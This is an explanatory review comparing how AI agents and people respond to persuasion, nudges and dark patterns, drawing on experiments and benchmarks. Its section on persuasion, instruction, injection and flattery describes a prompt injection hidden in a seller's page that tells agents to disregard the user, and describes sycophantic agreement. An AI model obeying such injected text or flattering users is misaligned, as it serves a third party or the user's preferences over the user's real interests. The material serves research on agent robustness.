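# Do AI agents respond to persuasive content differently from people?

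## What does it mean for an AI agent to be persuaded?

AI agents are programs in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web, buying goods, editing files and posting messages. While working, agents take in a lot of text that people, companies and other agents wrote to persuade, including advertisements, product reviews and political posts. Social scientists have studied for decades how such material affects people, but the study of how it affects agents is much newer. Comparing the two requires some care about what it could mean for a program to be persuaded.

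### How a message reaches an agent

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any function the model can call, such as a web search. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. Codex runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. When the user replies, the next prompt includes the reply and the earlier messages and tool calls.

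All of this text has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can process in one call. The window usually opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the agent. The user's messages come next, followed by tool output, such as the contents of a web page, an email or a file. An agent on a social network also receives a feed, a ranked selection of other accounts' posts. Text from different parties therefore arrives at different times, some of it long after the user has set the task (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026).

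Persuasive content can also reach an agent through other agents. In some systems, a lead agent sends out sub-agents to read sources, and each returns a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens according to Anthropic. The lead agent may see only a sub-agent's account of a persuasive passage, not the original page.

Most agents can also save text to a memory file and reread it in later sessions. In one example from Anthropic, a Claude model playing Pokémon kept notes over thousands of game steps and used them to resume its plans after each context reset. Users of the company's coding agent once had to add such notes themselves, but by July 2026 Claude was saving memories automatically, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). This matters for persuasion because an agent can now save a conclusion it drew from a one-sided article and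 reread it weeks later without the article.

None of these steps alters the model. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that determine how it turns input into output, stay as they were. What changes is the input. A language model computes probabilities for the next token from everything in its context window, so an added paragraph can change the probabilities of every answer that follows. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write the change as

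p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

where x is a question, y is the model's answer and c is the text that has accumulated in the context. The symbol ∅ stands for an empty context. The function p is the same on both sides of the arrow.

A person cannot undo having read a convincing article, but an agent loses the effect as soon as the article and everything derived from it leave the context. Another copy of the same model running at the same time is unaffected because it never read the article. However, anyone who can show the same text to a thousand copies can expect a similar shift in each of them.

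### Persuasion, instruction, injection and flattery

*To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (Bozdag, Mehri et al., 2026) defines a model's susceptibility as a shift in its initial response under persuasive prompting, either in its stance on a claim or in its behavior on a task. Measuring susceptibility also requires knowing how the model would respond with no message, since the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Here, susceptibility means how far an answer or choice moves after a persuasive message, compared with no message.

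Even so, a change in behaviour is not enough to establish persuasion. Suppose that a user asks an agent to buy an office printer and that the agent, left to itself, would choose model A. It might end up ordering model B for quite different reasons:

- Persuasion: the agent reads a review which argues that ink for model B costs half as much, and model B now comes out ahead in its comparison.
- Obeying an instruction: the user writes "get model B". The agent orders it, whatever its comparison favoured.
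- Prompt injection: a line hidden in a seller's web page tells agents to disregard the user's request and order model B, and the agent complies.
- Flattering agreement, which researchers call sycophancy: the user mentions a fondness for model B and asks which printer is better. The agent names model B, although nothing in its context about the printers themselves favours it.

The purchase is the same in each case, but the causes differ, and developers treat them differently. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's guide to the document that sets out how its models should behave, explains that each instruction has an authority level based on its source. These levels settle conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Text from a web page ranks below all of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes a rule from the first version of that document that,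 by default, the model must treat any instructions inside quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as information, not as instructions.

That rule is meant to stop injection and does very little about persuasion. The hidden line in the seller's page is an order, so an agent that follows the rule will not carry it out. But the review is information, which a good shopping agent is supposed to weigh. An agent could therefore resist every injected command and still be easily swayed by a slanted review.

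In practice, persuasion and prompt injection can overlap. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares prompt injection to phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people through pretexts and false trust, more than simple commands to override a prompt. An attacker who gives a plausible reason for an injected command is using both persuasion and injection. Persuasion experiments avoid this overlap when their messages argue for a claim without giving any commands.

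Sycophancy is harder to separate from persuasion. Jeong and colleagues warn that a new stance may reflect only surface compliance or "conversational alignment", with no effect on the agent's later decisions. Their own procedure has the agent restate the target position in its own words before the final measurement, so some agents may simply be following instructions. One remedy is to change one factor at a time. If the agent still switches to model B when the review is removed but the user's fondness remains, the switch did not depend on the review.

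An agent is sometimes right to be persuaded. Bozdag and colleagues argue that a model that never updated its answers would be brittle and unhelpful. They want models to accept well-reasoned corrections but resist manipulative framing and mere persistence. If the review is right about the ink, an agent that switches serves its user better than one that does not. To interpret a high susceptibility score, we therefore need to know whether the agent had good reason to be persuaded.

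### What the agent says, does and passes on

Studies of persuasion measure what an agent says it thinks, what it chooses or does, and what it passes on to others. To measure stated views, researchers ask for the agent's position on a claim before and after the message. Choices and actions include which product it buys or which file it edits, and it passes content on by posting, reposting or summarising. These outcomes often don't match, so researchers can't treat the stated view as the real measure of persuasion and the other two as its consequences.

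Geng and colleagues measured the effects of persuasion on statements and actions separately. They had one model try to persuade another over ten rounds of conversation, on moral dilemmas and on requests that raise safety concerns. Afterwards they asked the target model for its position and gave it a task in which each available action implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant implies something about veganism. A persuader that relied on facts changed the stated position of GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, in 72.7% of cases but its actions in only 43.3%. The same kind of persuader changed the actions of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model of the same year, more often than its statements (37.8% against 27.2%). A test that only asked for positions would therefore have rated GPT-5 as far more persuadable than Claude, even though their actions changed at fairly similar rates.

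Geng and colleagues suggest that an agent's actions depend on the demands of the task and on safety constraints as well as on its beliefs. The rest of the context window may also matter, since a direct question centres on the disputed claim, while a task surrounds it with tool descriptions, search results and the user's requirements, any of which may influence the agent more. Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent's view of the claim. Jeong and colleagues found that agents running the small model GPT-4.1 nano searched the web more after a persuasive conversation on an irrelevant topic than after a neutral one, whether or not their stated view had changed.

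An agent's posts may not show whether it has been persuaded. It may repost a claim because the claim is popular, or because its task is to summarise the feed, without changing its own answers. Its answers may also change without any sign of this in its posts. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studied a simulated network of agents running 2024 and 2025 models from OpenAI and Google. Only 0.18% of messages from the agents being persuaded announced a reversal of view, and 12.4% announced a softening, but repeated questioning showed that their views shifted much more than these messages suggested.

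People are inconsistent in similar ways. Geng and colleagues note that people give socially acceptable answers in surveys and then act otherwise. A gap between what agents say and what they do is therefore not by itself evidence that they differ from people. But a comparison has to use the same kind of measure for both, for example an agent's purchases and human purchases rather than human opinions.

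### The stance score

Simply asking an agent whether it agrees gives a coarse measure. An agent could move from near-certainty to serious doubt and still answer "agree" both times. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* uses a finer one, a stance score from 0 to 1 for how far an agent agrees with a statement. The agent sees the statement and seven options: strongly disagree, somewhat disagree, lean to disagree, neutral, lean to agree, somewhat agree and strongly agree. Instead of recording the option it picks, the researchers read off the probability that the model gives to each, and rescale the seven probabilities so that they add up to 1. Calling these p₁ to p₇, the score is

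b = Σ pₖ(k − 1)/6, summed over k = 1 to 7.

The term (k − 1)/6 places the options at equal distances, with "strongly disagree" at 0, "neutral" at 0.5 and "strongly agree" at 1. The score is the average position, weighted by probability. Take an agent with probabilities 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1:

b = (0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 6)/6 = 4.0/6 ≈ 0.67

Suppose an agent scores 0.50 before reading a persuasive message and 0.67, or "lean to agree", afterward. Its score has risen by 0.17, a full step on the scale. If an identical agent that read nothing drifted from 0.50 to 0.55 when asked again, the message accounts for only about 0.12 of the rise.

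The score can detect changes that a yes-or-no question would miss, but very different spreads of probability across the answers can produce the same score. An agent that puts all its probability on "lean to agree" scores 0.67, and so does one that puts a third on "strongly disagree" and two thirds on "strongly agree". Equal spacing between the answers is also an assumption. The score has no fixed relationship to behaviour either. A move from 0.55 to 0.75 may not change whether the agent buys something, while a move from 0.48 to 0.52 may.

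Comparing agents with people poses a more basic difficulty, because researchers can't directly observe the probability a person gives each option. They can apply the same formula to the answers of a hundred people, using the share who chose each option in place of pₖ. Changes in the two averages can still be compared, but the spread describes disagreement among individuals in the human case and how one model divides its probability in the agent's.

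### Three kinds of study

Claims that agents are more or less persuadable than people rest on experiments with quite different designs.

The most direct design has an agent act as itself and gives it the same message and choice as human participants, with a comparison group of each that saw no message. If highlighting an option raises its share of choices by 30 percentage points among agents and by 10 among people, that is a real difference between this model and these participants on this task, but it may not generalise. Developers replace models within months, and a new system prompt can change how an old model behaves. A thousand runs of one model also aren't equivalent to a thousand people, because the runs share the same weights and may share the same quirk.

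Many studies instead have an agent play a person. A persona prompt instructs the model to answer as, say, a 50-year-old conservative voter, and researchers compare its answers with survey data or earlier findings about such voters. This can show how well a model imitates human reactions. It is weak evidence about how agents respond when they aren't playing a person, because a mismatch with real voters may only mean that the model imitated them poorly.

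In *Too human to model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026) raise a deeper objection by imagining a simulated society in which agents decide whether to adopt a new product. One agent, Stony, is a cautious traditionalist. The designer needs Stony to stay in character but also to be capable of change. Language models don't remember earlier conversations, so the designer must also build a memory and tell the agent to use it. Each of these choices affects how easily Stony is persuaded. If a study finds that cautious characters resist persuasion, the result may therefore be due more to the prompt than to caution.

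Other experiments have no human comparison. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, for example, acknowledges in its limitations section that its dynamics were not checked against human data. Such experiments can show that agents change their positions, that one model changes more than another, or that an opposing voice affects the result, but they cannot show that people would have changed less. Using materials from human research does not make the results comparable either. Jeong and colleagues took their claims from an earlier Anthropic study in which, as Bozdag and colleagues describe it, people rated their agreement on a seven-point scale before and after reading an argument. The agents instead chose between two opposing statements, and they read different arguments, so subtracting one set of results from the other would not measure how agents differ from people.

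## How easily are people persuaded, and what do they share?

How easily people are persuaded varies widely with the setting, so any comparison with agents depends on the setting too. Election campaigns often change almost nobody's vote, but a ten-minute chat with a persuasive AI can shift people's opinions by ten points on a 100-point scale.

### Campaigns and advertisements

The smallest persuasive effects come from American general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments and similar studies in which real campaigns reached some voters and not others, by mail, phone, doorstep visits or advertising. Contact within two months of election day moved vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter in 800. The paper also includes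 nine original studies with a national canvassing organisation whose workers talked to voters face to face. The average effect in those studies was zero.

Voters are easier to persuade earlier in a general election campaign and on ballot measures. Contact more than two months before a general election shifted votes by about 2 points when measured immediately, although the estimate was imprecise and the effect had gone by election day in the few studies that checked. In ballot measures, where voters decide on a policy and see no party label, the average effect was 3.2 points. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that close to a general election, voters already know each candidate's party and have heard most of the arguments in the news, so a leaflet adds little.

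A follow-up by Broockman and Kalla supports this explanation. During the 2020 presidential election, they showed 291 messages to more than 113,000 people in four survey experiments. People changed their views more about candidates they knew less about, and messages with more information persuaded them more. Some abandoned their own party's candidate. So party loyalty only partly explains why people resist campaign messages, and those who resist another message may have already heard the information in it. This complicates comparisons with agents, since a language model may know far more than a typical voter about one topic and far less about another.

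Small average effects could hide large ones that cancel out, for example if an advertisement attracts Democrats and repels Republicans. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) looked for such differences in 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, the advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for attacks and positive messages.

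*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the small effects of individual advertisements add up over hundreds of them. The study removed all political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Among about 63,000 participants, this had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates. The results rule out an effect larger than 0.024 standard deviations on opinions of Donald Trump. However, campaigns showed most of their presidential advertisements to their own supporters, whose opinions could not become much more favorable, and the study did not test advertising earlier in the year.

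### What AI-written messages do to people

Research on AI persuasion mostly uses surveys in which people read one message or have one conversation and then immediately answer questions, and effects tend to be larger in these conditions. In *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, Nickerson and Rogers (2020) warn that experiments which isolate a message from the "chaotic din of real-world politics" probably overstate its effect in a campaign.

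Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three such experiments in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. Participants read a short argument for a policy, written by either an early OpenAI model (GPT-3 or GPT-3.5) or an ordinary person. A control group read about an unrelated subject. The AI messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. For a ban on assault weapons, the increases were 1.8 and 2.4 points. Neither difference between AI and human messages was statistically significant. About 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it.

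A conversation can persuade people more than a single message. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. A conversation with GPT-4o moved agreement by about 9 points out of 100, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message, so the advantage of conversation may depend on the model or on how the conversation is designed.

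Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring the argument to the individual made conversations only about 0.4 points more persuasive. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. But the facts-and-evidence instruction also reduced accuracy. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under that instruction and 78% of the time under the others. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, because explicitly telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

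The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most effective model, instructions and training could shift opinions by 15.9 points on average and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. These shifts are among the largest in the literature, but they would still leave most opponents short of full agreement. About 30% of the AI's claims would be inaccurate.

Candidate preferences, which campaigns find hard to change, also shift in these conditions. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This is consistent with the field experiments, because the participants gave the chatbot several minutes of attention, heard no reply from the other side and answered straight afterwards.

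### AI persuaders against human ones

These findings don't establish that AI is more persuasive than humans are. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. However, results varied widely between studies, and the meta-analysis only covers studies found by May 2025.

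One of the seven is particularly useful because people had money at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-option questions. Most participants chatted with a partner while answering, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 Anthropic model) or a human who earned a bonus for getting them to choose an assigned answer. The assigned answer was right on some questions and wrong on others, and participants knew their partner might mislead them.

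People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When a partner argued for the correct answer, accuracy rose to 78.0% with a paid human and 82.4% with Claude. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with Claude, so the drop was about twice as large with Claude (15 points against 8). Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude's confident language made it more persuasive. Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than the human partners did, and these words were associated with greater compliance.

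But Claude's advantage over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point per question, mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Participants who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were less likely to follow it afterwards. One-shot experiments can't measure this kind of learning, so they may overstate how persuadable people are by a source they meet repeatedly. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders, although it misled people more often.

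Newer models may be more persuasive than people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four 2025 chatbots with a campaign-style video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition fees. The video raised the share of participants who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. However, the video lasted at most a minute, while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words and could answer objections. The comparison is relevant to a campaign choosing between the two, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a person in the same conversation. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that instructing models to use information didn't make them more persuasive overall, and it made GPT-4.1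 less persuasive.

### Telling true news from false

People are fairly good at recognising false news when asked to judge it. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 experimental articles covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen true item would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one about 79% of the time.

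Pfänder and Altay found that people doubted true news more than they believed false news, by 0.32 standard deviations. People were also more sceptical of news that went against their politics, but the study found no evidence that politics made them worse at telling true news from false. An AI agent would therefore differ from people if it believed every headline, or if it judged every headline correctly.

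These experiments used false items that fact-checkers had already identified, and participants knew they were being asked about accuracy. Outside an experiment, someone scrolling through a feed may never consider whether an item is accurate.

### Why people share what they would not call accurate

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, showed the same headlines to two groups of Americans. They asked one group whether each headline was accurate and the other whether they would consider sharing it. When false headlines suited the participants' politics, the first group rated them accurate 18% of the time, while the second group said they would consider sharing them 37% of the time.

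People may share a false headline because they believe it, because it helps their side even though they know it is false, or because they don't think about its accuracy. To separate these reasons, Pennycook and colleagues had some participants judge each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. Sharing of false headlines fell by about half, which the researchers attribute to inattention. Another third of the original sharing came from people who believed the headline, and only 16% came from people who would share it even after judging it inaccurate.

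These were stated intentions in a survey, and habit may matter more on a real platform. *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (Ceylan, Anderson and Wood, 2023) found that the 15% of participants with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the false news shared in its experiments. Motivation probably matters too. According to Scimex's *How good are people at spotting fake news?*, a press summary of the meta-analysis, Pfänder and Altay think that people may lack the motivation to use their ability to spot false news, or may use it selectively. They would rather change people's incentives and surroundings than teach them to spot fakes.

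A test of whether an agent can recognise a false story doesn't predict whether it will repost one. People sometimes share stories they can recognise as false, and an agent told to gain followers also has an incentive to ignore accuracy.

### Does false news really spread further and faster?

The best-known evidence is from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which traced about 126,000 cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. A cascade is an original post and its chain of retweets, and all of these cascades were about stories that fact-checking organisations had rated. Falsehoods were 70% more likely than true stories to be retweeted, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The largest 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000.

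False stories also spread through longer chains of shares and branched more widely. Removing suspected bots from the data left the main results unchanged, so the difference seems to have come from human choices. Vosoughi and colleagues suggest that novelty was one reason, since the false stories differed more from what users had recently seen, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

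The finding about hops mostly reflects the size of the cascades. A cascade of three people cannot be ten hops deep, so if false cascades are larger, they will tend to be deeper and wider even when people pass on true and false stories in the same way. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) compared true and false cascades of equal size, and almost all of the differences in shape disappeared. Matching on size does not always remove such differences, because they persisted between cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions.

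What survives is that the false cascades in this dataset were larger. Juul and Ugander conclude that true and false stories probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in how infectious they are, meaning how likely each exposure is to produce another share. A slight difference in infectiousness can make a large difference to size. In the simplest model, where each share causes R further shares on average and R is below 1, the expected size of a cascade is

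1/(1 − R).

If each share leads to an average of 0.90 further shares (R = 0.90), a cascade averages 10 shares. At R = 0.95, it averages 20. So false stories can spread much further than true ones even if people find them only slightly more attractive.

The results also do not cover all news. The study compares true and false rumours that fact-checkers had examined, and fact-checkers choose claims that are contested or already popular. A true story that needed checking may be quite unlike an ordinary news report, so the study's figures may not hold for average true and false articles.

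### Moral and emotional wording

Wording might make a message more likely to be shared. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate" or "blame", was associated with about 20% more retweets. Under their model, a tweet with three such words would get 1.2³ ≈ 1.7 times as many retweets as a similar tweet with none.

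This finding was a correlation, and later work has weakened the evidence for it. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, tested the moral-emotional model on other data. It predicted retweets no better than a deliberately absurd model based on how many times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet. With hundreds of thousands of tweets, almost any feature of the text can have a statistically significant association with sharing, even one that could not plausibly cause it.

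Brady and Van Bavel (2021) responded with *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, a preregistered replication and meta-analysis. They again found a positive association between moral and emotional words and sharing, but it was smaller than 20%. Such words probably accompany more sharing on average, though the amount varies by topic and their causal effect is uncertain. An agent that ignored them would therefore not clearly differ from people.

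### Most posts go nowhere

Ideas usually don't spread far from person to person, though studies of viral stories can give the impression that they do. *The structure of online diffusion networks* (Goel, Watts and Goldstein, 2012) examined sharing on seven online services, including a microblogging site and networked games. The vast majority of cascades were tiny and ended within one hop of the person who started them. Long chains of referral accounted for only a small fraction of all adoptions. Even the largest cascades often consisted mostly of people who had adopted directly from one of a few highly influential users.

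Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern in about a billion events on Twitter, reported in *The structural virality of online diffusion*. Some popular posts spread through long chains of people resharing from one another, but popularity more often depended on the size of the largest single broadcast, as when a celebrity with millions of followers shares a link. A post can therefore reach a huge audience even if few of the people who see that broadcast are persuaded to pass it on.

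The human baseline for judging agents is therefore low. If a message persuades one agent and then dies out, that is not unusual by human standards. To show that ideas spread more easily among agents than among people, researchers would have to find that a larger share of messages survive the second and third hops. A few spectacular examples would not be enough.

### Human figures for comparison

| Outcome | Human result | Source |
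|---|---|---|
| Vote choice after campaign contact close to a general election | About 0.1 percentage points | Kalla and Broockman |
| Policy support after one short message | 2 to 4 points out of 100 | Bai and colleagues |
| Political agreement after a conversation with an AI | About 9 points out of 100 on average, 16 with the most persuasive design | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Quiz accuracy when a partner argues for the wrong answer | Down 8 points with a paid human, 15 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Liu and colleagues |
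| Rating true news above false news | 1.12 standard deviations | Pfänder and Altay |
| Spread of ordinary posts | Most cascades end within one hop | Goel, Watts and Goldstein |

Most experiments on agents present a message in isolation and measure the response immediately, as the surveys do, so the survey figures are the fairer comparison. Almost any agent would look gullible next to the near-zero effect of real campaigns. These figures cover arguments and news. Nudges, dark patterns and adoption thresholds (how many others must adopt something before a person follows) need separate human measurements.

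## Do nudges and deceptive designs work better on agents than on people?

A nudge changes how options appear, for example by preselecting one of them, but leaves the options unchanged. A dark pattern is an interface that steers users into choices against their interests, such as a checkout page that adds insurance unless the buyer unticks a box. Many AI agents follow both more readily than people do, but some models respond about as much as people, and a few respond less. The gap also varies widely between experiments, even when they test the same models.

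### A game with hidden prizes

The most controlled comparison comes from Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*. They gave 14 language models a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player picks one of several baskets, each of which holds between 0 and 10 of each kind of prize. The player knows how many points each kind is worth but not how many prizes are in each basket, and usually pays 2 points to reveal a number. The final score is

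Σ pᵢnᵢ − cost of reveals

where pᵢ is the value of prize i and nᵢ is how many of them the chosen basket holds. Suppose prize A is worth 19 points and prize B is worth 11. A basket with eight As and four Bs is then worth 19 × 8 + 11 × 4 = 196 points, or 188 if the player paid for four reveals. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and the best possible strategy earns about 184.

The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from 2025. They saw the grid as text and called tools to reveal numbers or choose a basket. The human results came from an earlier experiment with a visual version of the game. There were four nudges:

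- Default: the player can accept or decline one basket at the start. It is the basket with the most prizes in total, regardless of their value.
- Suggestion: a message recommends a basket and reveals its largest number for free. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, an earlier version of the study, give the example "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" The suggestion is random and comes either before or after the player's first choice.
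- Highlight: revealing the numbers for one randomly chosen prize costs 1 point instead of 3.
- Optimal nudge: six numbers are visible from the start, and a mathematical model of human decision-making selects three of them to be as useful as possible.

People accepted the default basket 88% of the time, but chose the same basket 51% of the time when there was no default. Six models accepted the default 99% or 100% of the time. But five of the stronger reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did not differ significantly from people. These were o3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 2.5.

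The highlight produced a wider gap. When the highlighted prize was also the most valuable one, people looked there first 94% of the time. When it wasn't, people still did so 57% of the time, while eight of the models did so 83% to 100% of the time. This is weaker evidence of gullibility than it seems, because the highlight made the information cheaper as well as more noticeable, so starting with the 1-point reveals isn't necessarily a mistake.

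People took early suggestions 35% of the time and late ones 25% of the time. At least eight models took early suggestions more often than people did. Many models accepted between 42% and 77% of late suggestions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 13% and o3 Mini only 7%. Choosing at random among the six baskets would match the suggestion about 17% of the time, so o3 Mini seems to have avoided late suggestions, even though it took early ones more often than people did. The suggested basket was random in both cases, and its largest number is little evidence that it is better than the others, since every basket has one.

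The optimal nudge tests whether players can use better information, not just follow a recommendation. People earned 163 points when all the visible numbers were random and 175 when the mathematical model chose half of them. Most of the AI models improved too, with GPT-5 going from 172 to 180. GPT-4o Mini stayed between 130 and 138 points whichever numbers it saw, although it accepted every default.

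### Nudges in an online shop

Cherep acknowledges in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) that nudges may have different effects outside such a controlled game. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes another, more realistic experiment by his group. Agents running 17 models browsed an online shop and chose between two similar products, and 30 people chose between the same pairs. In some trials, one product page carried an extra line such as "This product is a best seller!"

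Such a line raised the chance that people would choose a product by 9.9 percentage points. The increase was 37.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 30 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models. But the effect was larger than in people for only eight of the 17 models. It was smaller for the other nine, and close to zero for several of them.

Those nine models weren't necessarily comparing the products carefully. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose whichever product it viewed first, and o4 Mini nearly always chose the one with the higher rating, so an extra line could hardly change either model's choice. When the researchers gave both products the same rating and price, the effect of the extra line rose from 7.7 to 48.4 points for o3 and from 13.4 to 53.3 for GPT-5. This version had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would also have become more susceptible.

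The averages across the experiment's ten lines also mix responses to empty cues with responses to real advantages. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and free shipping are better offers, which a sensible buyer should take into account. The most effective line was an endorsement from the product review site Wirecutter, which would be useful information if true.

Sellers may already be adapting to agents. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) analysed more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. After ChatGPT's release, the listings contained significantly more information that a model can use to select products. The experiments with people and agents mostly used cues marketers developed for people, so they may underestimate how much a page written for agents could influence their choices.

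### Deceptive websites

The largest gap between agents and people appears in tests of dark patterns. For *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 600 web tasks that each contained a dark pattern and collected 100 more from real websites. Every task could be completed without falling for the trick. They tested six agents and 200 people, who did not know that the study was about dark patterns.

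The dark patterns worked on people 31.0% of the time on the built websites and 33.4% on the real ones. They worked on agents 59.6% to 78.5% of the time on the built websites and 55.0% to 71.4% on the real ones. The most resistant agent ran o3, and the least resistant ran GPT-4o. When Cuvin and colleagues removed the dark patterns from the built websites, every agent completed nearly all the tasks, so the tasks themselves weren't too difficult.

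The gap depended on the type of trick. The results for the built websites were:

| Dark pattern | People affected | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction, such as a pop-up that blocks the way | 44% | 86–100% |
| Social proof, such as a claim that many others bought an item | 18% | 60–94% |
| Urgency, such as a countdown | 23% | 50–88% |
| Misdirection, such as a trick question | 23% | 47–66% |
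| Forced action, such as an apparently compulsory sign-up | 34% | 46–72% |
| Sneaking, such as an item added to the basket | 55% | 50–86% |

Sneaking worked on more than half of people but in only half of the attempts by the o3 agent. Social proof worked on few people but on most agents, although comparing how agents and people respond to others' choices requires more specific experiments than this one.

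Another test found almost no gap. For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) inserted dark patterns into 55 live shopping and service websites, and most of the 29 participants believed the designs belonged to the sites. People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the best of five agents avoided 68.3%. People did almost the same in DECEPTICON, where they avoided about two thirds of the tricks, but agents did much worse there, even though both studies included agents running GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

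The participants in SusBench were young, well educated and frequent online shoppers, but that can't explain why the agents did better. One possible reason is what the dark patterns promoted. In one SusBench example, a false claim of popularity promotes a free trial unrelated to the agent's task. In one DECEPTICON example, the user asks for "the best Air Fryer" and the dark pattern promotes one of the air fryers. The agent has to decide what "best" means, and the promotion looks like relevant evidence. In SusBench, both people and agents avoided more than 85% of the fake social proof but fewer than half of the preselected options, trick wording and hidden information.

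### Failing for different reasons

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* that agents and people can fall for the same design for different reasons. They tested 16 dark patterns on six agents and 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other eight, with the option to stop it. Only about 11 people therefore saw each design in each condition, and the agent results are a single pass or fail per design.

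All six agents avoided the social proof, urgency and shaming designs, and so did all the people working alone. The designs that worked tended to hide information or require extra effort to avoid. Only a third of people changed a harmful preselected setting. Four of the agents left it as it was, while Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent stopped to ask the user.

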